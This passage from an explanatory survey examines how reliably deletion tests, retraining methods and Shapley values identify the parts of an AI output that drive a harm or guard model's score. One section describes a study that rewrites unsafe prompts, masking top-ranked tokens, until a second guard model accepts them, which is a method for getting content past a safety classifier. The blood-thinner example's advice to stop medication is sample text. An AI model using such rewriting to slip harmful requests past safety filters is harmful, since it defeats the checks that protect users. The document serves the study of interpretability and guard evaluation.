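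The first step goes wrong if the tester deletes each sentence in turn, picks the one with the largest effect and compares it with the others, because the chosen sentence will always have the largest effect. Searching for large effects also tends to select deletions that damage the text. Hase and colleagues used a random search that tried many sets of words and kept the best. It beat LIME in 9 of 10 comparisons on the test that keeps only the chosen words. They also found that large effects were easier to find when the altered texts were unfamiliar to the model, because such texts more easily pushed its confidence to 0 or 1.

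The controls should match the chosen segment in structure as well as length. Cutting 12 scattered words may damage the text more than cutting one 12-word sentence, so scattered controls could make the sentence look unimportant.

### How many controls a test needs

With 50 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, which is low enough to test one segment at the usual 0.05 limit. Testing all 40 sentences of an answer creates 40 chances of a false positive, so the Bonferroni correction divides the limit by the number of tests, giving 0.05/40 = 0.00125. The smallest possible p-value with m controls is 1/(m + 1), so each sentence needs at least 799 controls. Giving every sentence its own controls would require about 32,000 scorings, which would take from 12 minutes to more than seven hours at the speeds of Delaunay's models.

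A short output may not contain enough different controls. In a 40-sentence answer, each sentence has only 39 others to compare with, so the p-value cannot go below 1/40. A longer answer doesn't help, because with n sentences the smallest p-value is 1/n while the Bonferroni limit is 0.05/n. There are more random runs of words, but an 800-word answer has only 781 different 20-word runs, still fewer than the 799 needed. Most of these runs also overlap with others and start or end mid-sentence.

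In the five-sentence answer about blood thinners, the lowest possible p-value for the dangerous sentence was 0.2, even though its deletion effect was 0.77 and the next largest was 0.02. For short outputs, reporting the effects is more informative than reporting p-values. P-values are more useful when the tester checks one segment in each of many outputs to test whether a method of choosing segments works in general.

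### ICE: random controls under two operations

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) reports a large set of tests of this second kind on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models did four tasks in English: judging whether short film reviews were positive, doing the same for long reviews, sorting news by topic, and deciding whether one sentence followed from another. None of the tasks was harm detection.

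For each text, an explanation method chose the most important 20% of the tokens. One method used the model's attention weights and the other used gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each token. Basu and Chakraborty then ran a keep-only test, the reverse of a deletion test: they kept the chosen tokens and removed or replaced everything else. They measured how much of the original score survived:

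retention = (score with only the chosen tokens − score of an empty text) / (score of the full text − score of an empty text).

In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78, and an empty text scores 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous seductive" gives 0.72, so retention is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. Their second operation, retrieval infill, fills the gaps with tokens from other texts in the dataset, excluding tokens that would reveal the answer. This produces "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores 0.61, for a retention of 0.39.

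They repeated each test with 50 random sets of tokens, each the same size as the explanation. The *win rate* is the share of these controls that the explanation beat. For the two adjectives, it was 92% with deletion and 68% with infill. They averaged win rates over 500 texts per task and treated an average above 55% as evidence in the explanation's favor.

Across the 28 combinations of model and task for attention, changing the operation moved the win rate across the 55% line five times:

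| Model and task | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1, long reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek, short reviews | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| GPT-2, short reviews | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| LFM2, news topics | 57.0% | 51.1% |

The 44-point gap for Llama 3.2 is exceptional. In half of the 28 settings, the two win rates were within 3 points of each other, and three of the five changes came from gaps of less than 9 points near the line. On long reviews, most models' explanations did better with infill than with deletion, probably because deleting 80% of a long text leaves very little that resembles a review.

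The random controls also showed that the tokens chosen by an explanation method sometimes did worse than random ones. With deletion, the two methods had win rates below 50% in 18 of 56 settings. Gradients accounted for 14 of the 18, and in some of the texts they had ranked "a" above words like "gorgeous". However, nine of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%. These may be no different from random, since the margins of error that Basu and Chakraborty give for some other settings reach about 5 points.

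In a separate comparison, they calculated ERASER-style scores for steps in models' written reasoning. The comparison covered 120 settings, one for every combination of ten large commercial models, six reasoning tasks and two measures. They counted an ERASER-style score above 0.5 as positive and compared it with the win rate. The two results differed in 53 settings, and in 49 of these the ERASER-style score was positive while the win rate was not. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama 70B had an apparently excellent comprehensiveness score of 0.95, but removing random steps did just as much damage, and its win rate was 19%.

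The exact number of disagreements depends on the two cutoffs they chose. They also compared against raw ERASER scores, whereas DeYoung and colleagues had reported random rankings alongside LIME's. The comparison is therefore an argument for always including the random baseline.

### When several operations agree

Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two operations. They regard the evidence as strong if the results agree, and otherwise treat the two results as bounds on the answer. Agreement makes one kind of error less likely. If cutting a sentence and replacing it with neutral text both lower the harm score by 0.60, the drop is unlikely to come from a quirk of either operation.

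Their check on whether agreement can be trusted is small. In four cases, gradients had picked an unimportant-looking word such as "a", and both operations gave a win rate of 0%. In two cases that they considered faithful, both operations gave win rates above 77%. But their only evidence that those two cases are faithful is the high win rates, so this part of the check is circular.

Operations can also agree because they share a bias. In the film-review example from *Robust Infidelity*, the score ended at 94.8% positive with masking and 94.6% with cutting. This agreement is weak evidence about the effect of the words of praise, because the classifier apparently rates almost any fragment as positive. ICE's two operations also share a weakness, since both produce ungrammatical text ("gorgeous seductive" and "gorgeous a seductive an"). When two operations err in the same direction, the right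 answer can lie outside the range between them. In the second invented case at the start of this section, cutting might give a deletion effect of 0.05 and masking 0.03, when the content contributed 0.30 to the score.

Some errors occur with every operation. Removing an instruction makes a later "do the same" lose its meaning, and a guard that relies on the user's prompt will give nearly the same score however the response is changed.

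In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) study *missingness bias*, a systematic push towards one class when parts of the input are missing. They show a classifier that correctly finds a tumor in a brain scan, but changes its answer to "healthy" when they black out other parts of the image and leave the tumor visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often a model predicts each class on intact and altered inputs. They tested images, tables and medical exam questions, using Llama 3.1 for the exam questions, and found that changing what replaced the missing parts reduced the bias inconsistently.

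Their remedy applies a simple linear correction to the model's raw outputs, without changing the model itself. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) also proposes recalibration, after finding that image and table classifiers give unreliable probabilities on altered inputs. Sridhar and colleagues fit their correction so that an altered input gets the same verdict as the intact one, which is a drawback for harm tests because the verdict ought to change if the missing part was the harmful part.

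A tester can check for this bias by removing random harmless sentences from outputs whose harmful passages people have already marked, then averaging the deletion effects. If the average is well below zero, gaps raise this scorer's harm scores, and a small deletion effect is weak evidence that a sentence is harmless. If the average is well above zero, even harmless sentences will appear to matter. The tester can also rephrase a few harmful sentences without changing their meaning and measure how much the score changes. A deletion effect no larger than that change could come from wording alone.

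## Retraining the scorer on text with parts removed

If a scorer misjudges texts with gaps because it never saw any in training, one remedy is to train it on such texts. Some researchers test each explanation method by removing the parts it ranked as important from all the data, then training new models on what remains. Others train one model on data with random parts missing, then run ordinary deletion tests on it.

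### How remove-and-retrain works

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, to compare methods that rank the pixels of an image by importance. The steps are:

1. Train a classifier, and have the explanation method rank the pixels of every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of each image's pixels with an average color.
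3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with randomly chosen pixels and compare.

If the method found the pixels that matter, accuracy should fall further than with random removal. Hooker and colleagues removed 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels and trained five classifiers at each level. They used photographs from ImageNet (about 1.3 million training images of many kinds of object), Food 101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species).

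"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" supports retraining mainly with a control in which pixels were replaced at random. Replacing 90% of the pixels cut the original ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images was therefore still there, and most of the original classifier's drop in accuracy came from unfamiliar input.

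Another test of ROAR used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. Features were removed in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the features had been ranked well, but with retraining it held steady until all 12 were gone.

On photographs, the results were bad for several popular methods. This table gives the retrained classifiers' accuracy after 90% removal, where a lower figure means a better ranking:

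| How the pixels were chosen | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.5% | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Gradients | 66.8% | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.4% | 75.7% | 59.8% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, using gradients | 11.1% | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| VarGrad, using gradients | 10.4% | 15.7% | 9.2% |

Gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop (a variant of gradients) all did worse than random and worse than a simple edge detector that doesn't use the classifier. SmoothGrad, which averages the estimates from 15 noisy copies of the image, generally didn't help. Squaring the estimates before averaging them, or taking their variance, as VarGrad does, helped greatly, but Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why.

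The failures were less clear when fewer pixels were removed. At 10% removal, Guided Backprop beat the random baseline on all three datasets, though by less than two percentage points. A deletion test on an AI model's output usually removes a small part of the text, so it is closer to the 10% setting than to the 90% setting.

### When accuracy holds up for the wrong reason

A retrained classifier may stay accurate either because the explanation method chose unimportant pixels or because other pixels carry the same information as the removed ones. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and address it by testing several removal levels. If a group of pixels is redundant, accuracy should drop sharply once the last of them is removed.

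In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) argue that ROAR can still fail to tell a better ranking from a worse one. In their simplified example, two of three pixels distinguish the classes, and either one is enough. One explanation method ranks the more distinctive pixel first and the other ranks it second. Accuracy falls only after both pixels are removed, so ROAR gives both methods the same result.

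In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021), Madsen, Meade and colleagues masked some of the top-ranked tokens in a text dataset, retrained the model, ranked the remaining tokens again with the new model, and repeated the process. A token that looked unimportant while its duplicate was present can then move up the ranking. They tested four explanation methods on eight datasets with two kinds of language model. Which methods beat random masking depended on both the model and the task, whereas Hooker and colleagues had found much the same pattern on all three image datasets.

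Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the shape of the removed region can reveal the label, which is another reason accuracy can stay high. Suppose a classifier is trained to detect whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good explanation method marks the object, so the tester removes pixels on the left of some images and on the right of others. The retrained classifier can then label every image correctly from the position of the missing pixels, and ROAR would rate the explanation method as poor.

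They express this in terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let C be the correct class, M the shape of the removed region, and x′ the image after removal. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels once the shape of the removed region is known, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second is the class information in the shape alone. The third is the class information the shape would add for someone who already has the altered image. A fixed filler color makes the holes obvious, so the third term is close to zero and does little to offset the second.

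This leak can be large. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on the shapes, without any pixels from the photographs. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier trained on full images.

Random holes carry no information about the class, so the leak raises accuracy for the explanation methods but not for the random control. Hooker and colleagues used a fixed filler, so some of the methods that did worse than random may have found the right pixels. One method that failed their test, SmoothGrad with integrated gradients, ranked last of four in Rong and colleagues' tests with a fixed filler, but first when they filled each hole with a noisy blend of the neighboring pixels. With the same change, VarGrad fell from second place to last.

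The blended filler also made the results more consistent. A good explanation method should do well whether the tester removes the most important pixels first or the least important first. With the fixed filler and retraining, the rankings from these two orders had a correlation of −0.01, and the blend raised it to 0.61. Retraining made little difference to the rankings once the blend was used, so Rong and colleagues dropped it. Their version, called ROAD, tests an explanation method in 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

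Text has no direct equivalent of the blend, because no word is halfway between two neighboring words. The leak could still occur if an explanation method picks one long instruction in harmful outputs and scattered words in harmless ones. A scorer retrained on masked text could then learn that a long run of masks indicates unsafe content. Filling the gaps with model-written text would hide them better, but it can add new content.

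### A different model, and no result for a single output

ROAR measures the accuracy of new models, while the explanations describe the original one. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy drops more than it does with random removal, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't drop, they think the inputs were either useless to the original model or redundant.

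Their own artificial data shows a problem with this reply. They generated the features from the formula

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10,

where the label depends on whether z is above zero. Only four features contain z, but all 16 contain the noise η, which is about ten times as strong. A model can use the other 12 features to estimate this noise and subtract it from the four useful ones. The original model probably did so, which would explain why its accuracy fell when the 12 disappeared. A new model can learn to cancel the noise by comparing the four remaining features with each other.

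ROAR therefore shows that a new model can work without the 12 features, while the test without retraining shows that the original model relied on them. Someone who asks why a filter flagged an output needs to know what that filter relied on, even if another filter could work without it.

ROAR also cannot explain a single decision. As Hase and colleagues point out, it evaluates large sets of explanations at once. It gives an accuracy for one explanation method over a whole test set. A good result would be a reason to trust that method in general, but it would not confirm that sentence 3 of the blood-thinner answer accounts for the score of 0.92.

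Training time is another obstacle. The guard model in *Safety Reconstructed* took 6 hours and 45 minutes to train on one graphics processor. Testing five removal levels with five repetitions each would take 25 training runs, or about seven days, for each explanation method, plus another seven days for the random control.

### Training once on randomly masked text

Training one scorer on text with random gaps avoids much of this work, and the tester can then run deletion tests on individual outputs. Because the gaps are random, they also don't reveal the label during training. Hase and colleagues add an altered copy of each text in a training batch. The copy keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens and the full text's label. They call this *counterfactual training*.

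On six text datasets, retraining on text with parts removed lowered accuracy on intact text by an average of 0.7 percentage points. On text with tokens removed at random, the retrained models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones. The choice between masking the tokens, cutting them and setting their internal values to zero made almost no difference.

The measured importance of words also fell. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the words that Hase and colleagues' random search picked had an average comprehensiveness of 0.56 for ordinary models and 0.32 for models trained on altered text. Damage to the text may have inflated the score for the ordinary models, but the models trained on altered text may also rely on different words.

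How the methods compared changed less than the size of the effects. Of the eight methods of choosing words, the same one had the highest comprehensiveness for both kinds of model on four of five datasets.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, vary the amount of masking more widely. They leave half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they pick a masking rate at random between 0 and 100% and mask that share of its tokens. They tested this *masked fine-tuning* with the language model RoBERTa on 16 datasets and found no loss of accuracy on intact text. Training took about twice as many passes through the data.

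They then checked whether masked texts had become normal input for the models. In the first check, they masked every token, which leaves only the length of the text. A model should then do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. Ordinary models did worse than that baseline, while models with masked fine-tuning generally matched it.

For the second check, Madsen and colleagues recorded the model's internal values on masked validation texts, then calculated how unusual the values were for each masked test text. They masked the test texts according to each explanation method's ranking, because targeted gaps can produce unusual values even in a model trained on many random ones. Only the models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. They note that passing doesn't prove the texts are normal input, because the test can only detect abnormal input.

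Deletion tests did well on these models. On film reviews, Madsen and colleagues masked tokens in order of supposed importance and measured how far accuracy fell below its level with random masking. Averaged over all masking rates, the gap was 51.6 percentage points when they ranked tokens by single deletions and 12.2 when they used gradients. Much of this advantage comes from the sign of the deletion effect, since the gap for single deletions dropped to 16.6 points when they ignored it. The measure also favors deletion somewhat, because it works by masking tokens too.

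### What the labels teach a harm scorer

All this training gives the shortened text the full text's label, which causes a problem when the label is about harm. If a random deletion removes the dangerous sentence from the blood-thinner answer, the remaining four sentences are harmless but still labeled "unsafe". The scorer then learns to estimate from the remaining text whether the full output was unsafe, whereas a deletion test requires it to judge whether the remaining text itself is unsafe.

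Suppose half of the training outputs about blood thinners were unsafe. With sentence 3 masked, the scorer might reasonably return 0.50, because the missing sentence could have been good or bad advice. The deletion effect would then be 0.42, compared with 0.77 in the original example. Sentence 3 would still rank first, but the shortened answer would look borderline even though it is safe.

Developers could avoid this by relabeling the shortened copies. If people have already marked the harmful passages in the training data, developers can label a copy "safe" when it no longer contains any of them. Marking the passages would add human work to a method that otherwise needs only random masks.

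### F-Fidelity and the case for plain deletion

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, then limits how much is removed when testing an explanation. Suppose the copy was fine-tuned on texts with up to 10% of the words missing, and an explanation marks 200 words of an 800-word answer as important. Removing all 200 would take out 25% of the words, more than in any text the copy was fine-tuned on. F-Fidelity instead removes a random selection of at most 80 of the 200 at a time and averages the results over many draws.

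To check whether this gives the right answers, Zheng and colleagues took reasonable explanations and replaced 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of each with random noise. A good test should rank the versions from least to most noisy. They scored each test's ranking from −1 (the right order) to 1 (exactly backwards). On one set of photographs, using an explanation method called GradCAM, F-Fidelity scored −0.60, ordinary removal scored 0.81, and ROAR scored 0.99, which means ROAR ranked the explanations almost exactly backwards.

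Ordinary removal worked much better on text. On film reviews and BoolQ, it ranked the noisy explanations almost perfectly without any extra training, so F-Fidelity could improve very little. Zheng and colleagues recommend ordinary removal for models that tolerate missing input, as many text classifiers do. A tester can check a model's tolerance by masking random parts of the text and measuring how much accuracy falls.

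This is compatible with what Hase and colleagues found on text, where the size of the effects changed a lot but the best method usually stayed the same. Zheng and colleagues asked only whether a test ranks explanations of very different quality correctly on average. Ordinary deletion may therefore be good enough to compare explanation methods on text, even if the exact deletion effect for one sentence is unreliable.

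### Explaining an altered scorer

Retraining a scorer on masked text produces a different model from the one that flagged the output. Hase and colleagues object to EVAL-X, an earlier method that trains a separate model to evaluate explanations, because the separate model's results may not apply to the model that does the task. F-Fidelity is open to the same objection because it tests explanations on a fine-tuned copy of the original model.

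The methods of Hase and colleagues and Madsen and colleagues avoid the problem if the developer also deploys the newly trained model. The deletion test then examines the model that makes the decisions, but it cannot explain decisions the old model made before the switch. The developer would also have to check that the new scorer still detects harm, because none of these three projects trained a guard model.

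A tester who cannot replace the deployed scorer can run the same deletions on both the deployed scorer and the retrained copy. If deleting sentence 3 has by far the largest effect on each, damage to the text is a less likely explanation for the result. If the deletion has a large effect only on the deployed scorer, that scorer may be reacting to the gap left in the text. The copy may also have learned to rely on something else, so the disagreement does not establish the cause.

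### LLaDA-Guard

LLaDA-Guard, the guard model in *Safety Reconstructed*, handles masked text whenever it scores anything. Its developers built it from LLaDA, a language model trained to fill in masked words anywhere in a text. Most guard models predict the word "safe" or "unsafe" after the text. LLaDA-Guard instead measures how well each label predicts the text itself:

s = log p(text | context, unsafe) − log p(text | context, safe).

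When the guard scores a reply, the context is the user's prompt. A positive s means the words are more likely under the label "unsafe" than under "safe". For example, if the log-probability is −40.0 under "unsafe" and −42.4 under "safe", s is 2.4. If safe and unsafe texts are equally common, s is the log-odds of "unsafe", so 2.4 corresponds to a probability of about 0.92.

The guard can only estimate these log-probabilities. By default, it masks a random 15% of the text, measures how well it can predict the missing words under each label, and averages over three random masks. On a validation set, masking up to 40% of the text hardly changed how well it ranked unsafe texts above safe ones, so a single masked token is unlikely to disrupt its scoring.

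To find the tokens behind a verdict, *Safety Reconstructed* masks one token at a time and calculates

Δ(i) = s − s with token i masked.

This is the ordinary deletion effect, measured in log-odds with masking as the removal operation. Measuring it takes longer than on most guards because each score uses three masks under two labels, while a typical guard needs one pass. The random masks also add noise, so a tester should reuse the same masks for every version or average over more of them.

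*Safety Reconstructed* tests these rankings by rewriting unsafe prompts. LLaDA-Guard masks the highest-ranked tokens and fills the gaps with words that fit the label "safe". Another guard model, Qwen3Guard 8B, then judges the new prompt. The process repeats until the judge accepts the prompt or the rewriting reaches its limit on masked tokens. For comparison, the same test used tokens ranked by the attention weights of LLaDA-Guard and other guards. These are the average shares of prompts that the judge accepted across three datasets:

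| How the tokens were ranked | Lowest limit | Highest limit |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard, masking one token at a time | 37.6% | 60.7% |
| LLaDA-Guard, attention | 21.3% | 53.0% |
| WildGuard, attention | 14.0% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, attention | 14.1% | 48.1% |

Single-token masking had its largest advantage when the rewriting could change the fewest tokens, which is where a good ranking should matter most. Rewriting guided by single-token masking also changed Qwen3Guard's verdicts more often than rewriting guided by Qwen3Guard's own attention weights. One scorer's deletion effects can therefore help change another scorer's verdict, although running the deletions on Qwen3Guard itself might have worked even better.

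The 60.7% average does not match the results for the separate datasets. *Safety Reconstructed* reports 99.0% on XSTest, 55.0% on ToxicChat and 17.0% on the OpenAI Moderation set. These average 57.0%, almost the same as the 57.1% it reports for the second-highest limit, so the separate results may come from that setting.

The test also doesn't show how much of the success came from the ranking. LLaDA-Guard chose replacement words to make the prompt safe, and the test had no control that replaced randomly chosen tokens. In one example, a request for ways to cause the end of the world became a request for ways to understand the universe. That kind of replacement could make a prompt safe even if the ranking were poor. On XSTest, 11 of the 13 attention-based rankings already led to success rates of at least 85%.

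A model also judged every rewrite, so an accepted prompt could still be harmful. Qwen3Guard's F1 score, which combines missed harm and false alarms, was only 0.69 on ToxicChat, one of the three datasets in the test.

These localization results are all for prompts. *Safety Reconstructed* didn't test whether LLaDA-Guard can find the harmful part of a reply, but it did test whether the guard's verdict on a reply depends on the prompt, by attaching the same 250 safe replies to safe and then unsafe prompts. With the unsafe prompts, the share of replies flagged rose by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard and 42 for Qwen3Guard, which makes LLaDA-Guard the more promising of the two for deletion tests on replies. NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which use separate instructions for judging replies, did better still, with increases of less than half a point.

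## Harmful content that appears more than once

Even if a scorer copes perfectly with gaps, its deletion effects can mislead when an output repeats its harmful advice. Chatbots often give their main advice early and restate it at the end, so this is not a rare case. In this invented version of the blood-thinner answer, sentences B and D give the same dangerous advice:

- A: Blood thinners lower the risk of clots and strokes.
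- B: You can stop your blood thinner today without asking your doctor.
- C: Drink water through the day and keep moving.
- D: There is no need to check with anyone before you give up the tablets.
- E: Call an ambulance if your face droops or your speech slurs.

| Text that the scorer receives | Harm score | Fall from the full answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.94 | |
| Without B | 0.92 | 0.02 |
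| Without D | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Without B and D | 0.12 | 0.82 |

Each sentence has a deletion effect of 0.02, the same as the harmless remark about bruises in the original answer. A tester who ranked the sentences by deletion effect might conclude that none of them mattered much. The scores are correct, because an answer with only one of the two sentences still contains the instruction to stop the medicine.

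Switching to log-odds helps very little, because removing one of the sentences lowers the log-odds by only 0.3, while removing both lowers them by 4.7. Random controls don't help either, because an effect of 0.02 is similar to the effect of removing any other sentence.

### When no single sentence is necessary

A single deletion works like the *but-for test* in law, which counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock* quotes the US Supreme Court's description of the test in *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020): "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". If the scorer flags anything above 0.5, neither B nor D passes this test, because the answer is still flagged when only one of them is deleted.

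Lawyers and philosophers call this *overdetermination*. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) gives the example of a firing squad in which Alice's bullet passes through Ben's heart just as Cynthia's passes through his brain. Either shot alone would have killed him, so neither was necessary, and the but-for test wrongly implies that neither shooter caused his death.

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, proposed a definition of *actual cause* that handles such cases. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, explain the idea with an election that Mr. B wins by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made the difference, but if five of the other voters had chosen his opponent, each remaining vote would have. The definition therefore allows the tester to change other parts of the situation first, and then asks whether the outcome depends on the candidate cause. (Further conditions rule out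 causes that only appear to matter because of the change.)

With sentence D removed, the answer scores 0.92 if sentence B stays and 0.12 if B is also removed, so B is a cause of the flag. D is a cause by the same reasoning. Sentence C is not a cause, assuming that no combination of other removals makes the verdict depend on it.

Chockler and Halpern also define a *degree of responsibility*,

1 / (k + 1),

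where k is the smallest number of changes needed before the outcome depends on the candidate. Each voter in the 11–0 election has a responsibility of 1/6, compared with 1 for each of the winner's voters in a 6–5 election. B and D each have a responsibility of 1/2, because one other sentence has to go first.

*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, which lets the tester hold other parts of the situation as they actually were, but not change them. In one of the paper's examples, lightning and an arsonist each start a fire big enough to burn down a forest. Under this version, neither fire alone is a cause, but the two together are, and each has a responsibility of 1/2.

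In the medical answer, this version treats B and D as a single joint cause. This makes it more useful for repairing the answer, because it shows which sentences must be removed together. The earlier version is better for finding every sentence that could have triggered the flag.

Responsibility also depends on the threshold. If the scorer flagged only answers scoring above 0.93, removing either sentence would keep the answer from being flagged. Each sentence would then have a responsibility of 1, even though the remaining text would still include the instruction to stop the medicine.

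The result also depends on how the scorer reads the text. A guard that reads the answer in order and stops at the first dangerous sentence would stop at B and never reach D, although D would have triggered it if B had been missing. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock arrives first. Suzy's throw has a responsibility of 1/2 and Billy's has 0, even though his would have broken the bottle a moment later.

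By the same reasoning, D has no responsibility for this guard's verdict, but it is just as dangerous to the user as B. Halpern and Pearl accept that causal claims hold only relative to a model of the situation, and here the model describes the guard, not the danger to the user.

### Shapley values for the two sentences

Responsibility needs a yes-or-no verdict, but *Shapley values* can divide the harm score itself. They come from the theory of cooperative games, where they share out a group's winnings among its members. The Shapley value of segment i is

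φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where n is the number of segments under test, v is the score, and the sum runs over every set S of the other segments. This equals the average rise in the score when i arrives, taken over every possible order.

With sentences A, C and E always in place, only two orders are possible for B and D:

| Order | Rise when B arrives | Rise when D arrives |
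|---|---|---|
| B, then D | 0.92 − 0.12 = 0.80 | 0.94 − 0.92 = 0.02 |
| D, then B | 0.94 − 0.92 = 0.02 | 0.92 − 0.12 = 0.80 |
| Average | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The two values add up to 0.82, the full effect of removing both sentences. They show a reviewer that B and D matter equally and together account for most of the score, which deleting either sentence alone did not reveal.

However, the reviewer might also expect that deleting B would lower the score by 0.41, to about 0.53. It would actually leave the score at 0.92. Here are three ways that two sentences could raise the score from 0.12 to 0.94:

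| How the sentences act | Score with only one | Effect of deleting one | Effect of adding the first one | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They repeat each other | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Their effects add up | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| They are harmful only together | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The Shapley values are identical in the first and last cases, even though deleting one sentence would fix the answer in the last case and do almost nothing in the first. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) explains why. A segment's Shapley value is its separate effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. B and D each have a separate effect of 0.80, and their interaction is 0.94 − 0.92 − 0.92 + 0.12 = −0.78. Half of that goes to each sentence, so each has a Shapley value of 0.80 − 0.39 = 0.41. The two parts can't be recovered from this total. Enouen and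 Liu prove that Shapley values are a reliable guide in general only when there are no interactions.

For two segments, the Shapley value is the average of the two effects in the table, so it is better to report both effects. If adding a sentence has a large effect but deleting it has a small one, that indicates repetition.

Each sentence's share also shrinks as the model repeats itself. If ten sentences gave the same advice and the total effect were still 0.82, each would have a Shapley value of about 0.08 and a responsibility of 1/10. Another sentence with a separate effect of 0.10 would rank above all ten. Each copy of the bad advice is as dangerous as it would be alone, so smaller shares make less sense here than they do for voters in a landslide.

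In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti (2026) replace the average with the minimum. They want to find which inputs a statistical model doesn't need, and Shapley values can give credit to inputs that add nothing. In their example, the first of three variables influences the second, the second influences the third, and only the third directly affects the outcome. Once the third is known, the other two add no information about the outcome, but their Shapley values are 2/6 and 5/6, compared with 11/6 for the third.

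Taking the minimum gives the first two variables a value of zero, which is right for that purpose. The minimum would be a bad choice for harm, because B and D would each go back to 0.02. The maximum, 0.80, would be more useful to a reviewer, because it identifies any sentence that could raise the score substantially by itself.

### Leave-one-out tests on groups of agents

Researchers face the same problem when they want to know how much each of several AI agents contributed to a joint answer. A *leave-one-out* test removes one agent and measures how much the answer's score falls. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) describe three agents that all give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Any one of them is enough for the full score, so leave-one-out gives each agent 0, while each agent's Shapley value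 is 14/3.

That example is a calculation, but Jiang and colleagues also tested three agents on 50 medical questions. The agents worked on different parts of each question, and a language model scored the combined answer against a list of criteria. In one case, agents A, B and C had Shapley values of 3, 11 and 0, while leave-one-out gave them 0, 8 and 0. These values would result if A's answer alone earned 6 points and B's alone earned the same 6 plus another 8. Removing A would then leave the score unchanged, because B covered everything A contributed.

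Over all 50 questions, the leave-one-out rankings had a correlation of 0.575 with the Shapley rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement. Jiang and colleagues then assumed that every agent had an identical twin, and the correlation fell to 0. Their figures for the other methods did not change, which suggests that they calculated the correlation of 0 from the assumption without rerunning the agents. The scores measure answer quality, so the study supports the point about repetition but contains no evidence about harm scorers.

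### Scoring a sentence by itself

A keep-only test scores each sentence alone, so it can find repeated harm that a deletion test misses because another copy remains. If B and D each score 0.88 alone, the tester finds both by scoring each sentence once. Legal scholars have a similar remedy for the but-for test, called NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). It counts something as a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that is enough for the outcome but would not be enough without it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares NESS with the definition of causation he developed with Pearl.

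One weakness of keep-only tests is that a lone sentence looks nothing like a normal reply. The tester could instead insert each sentence into a safe answer to the same question. For example, adding B to sentences A, C and E would raise the score from 0.12 to 0.92. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) recommends a similar test for the internal parts of neural networks. Researchers often switch off one part at a time, which can miss parts that do the same job. Mueller suggests also activating a part when it would normally be inactive, to see whether that produces the behavior.

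A high score from either test shows that the sentence can trigger this scorer in that setting, but not that every answer containing the sentence is harmful. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a guarantee is often impossible. The paper calls an explanation *sufficient* if every text that contains the selected part gets the same label as the original. For example, the word "great" is not a sufficient explanation for a review being labeled positive, because a negative review can contain "not great".

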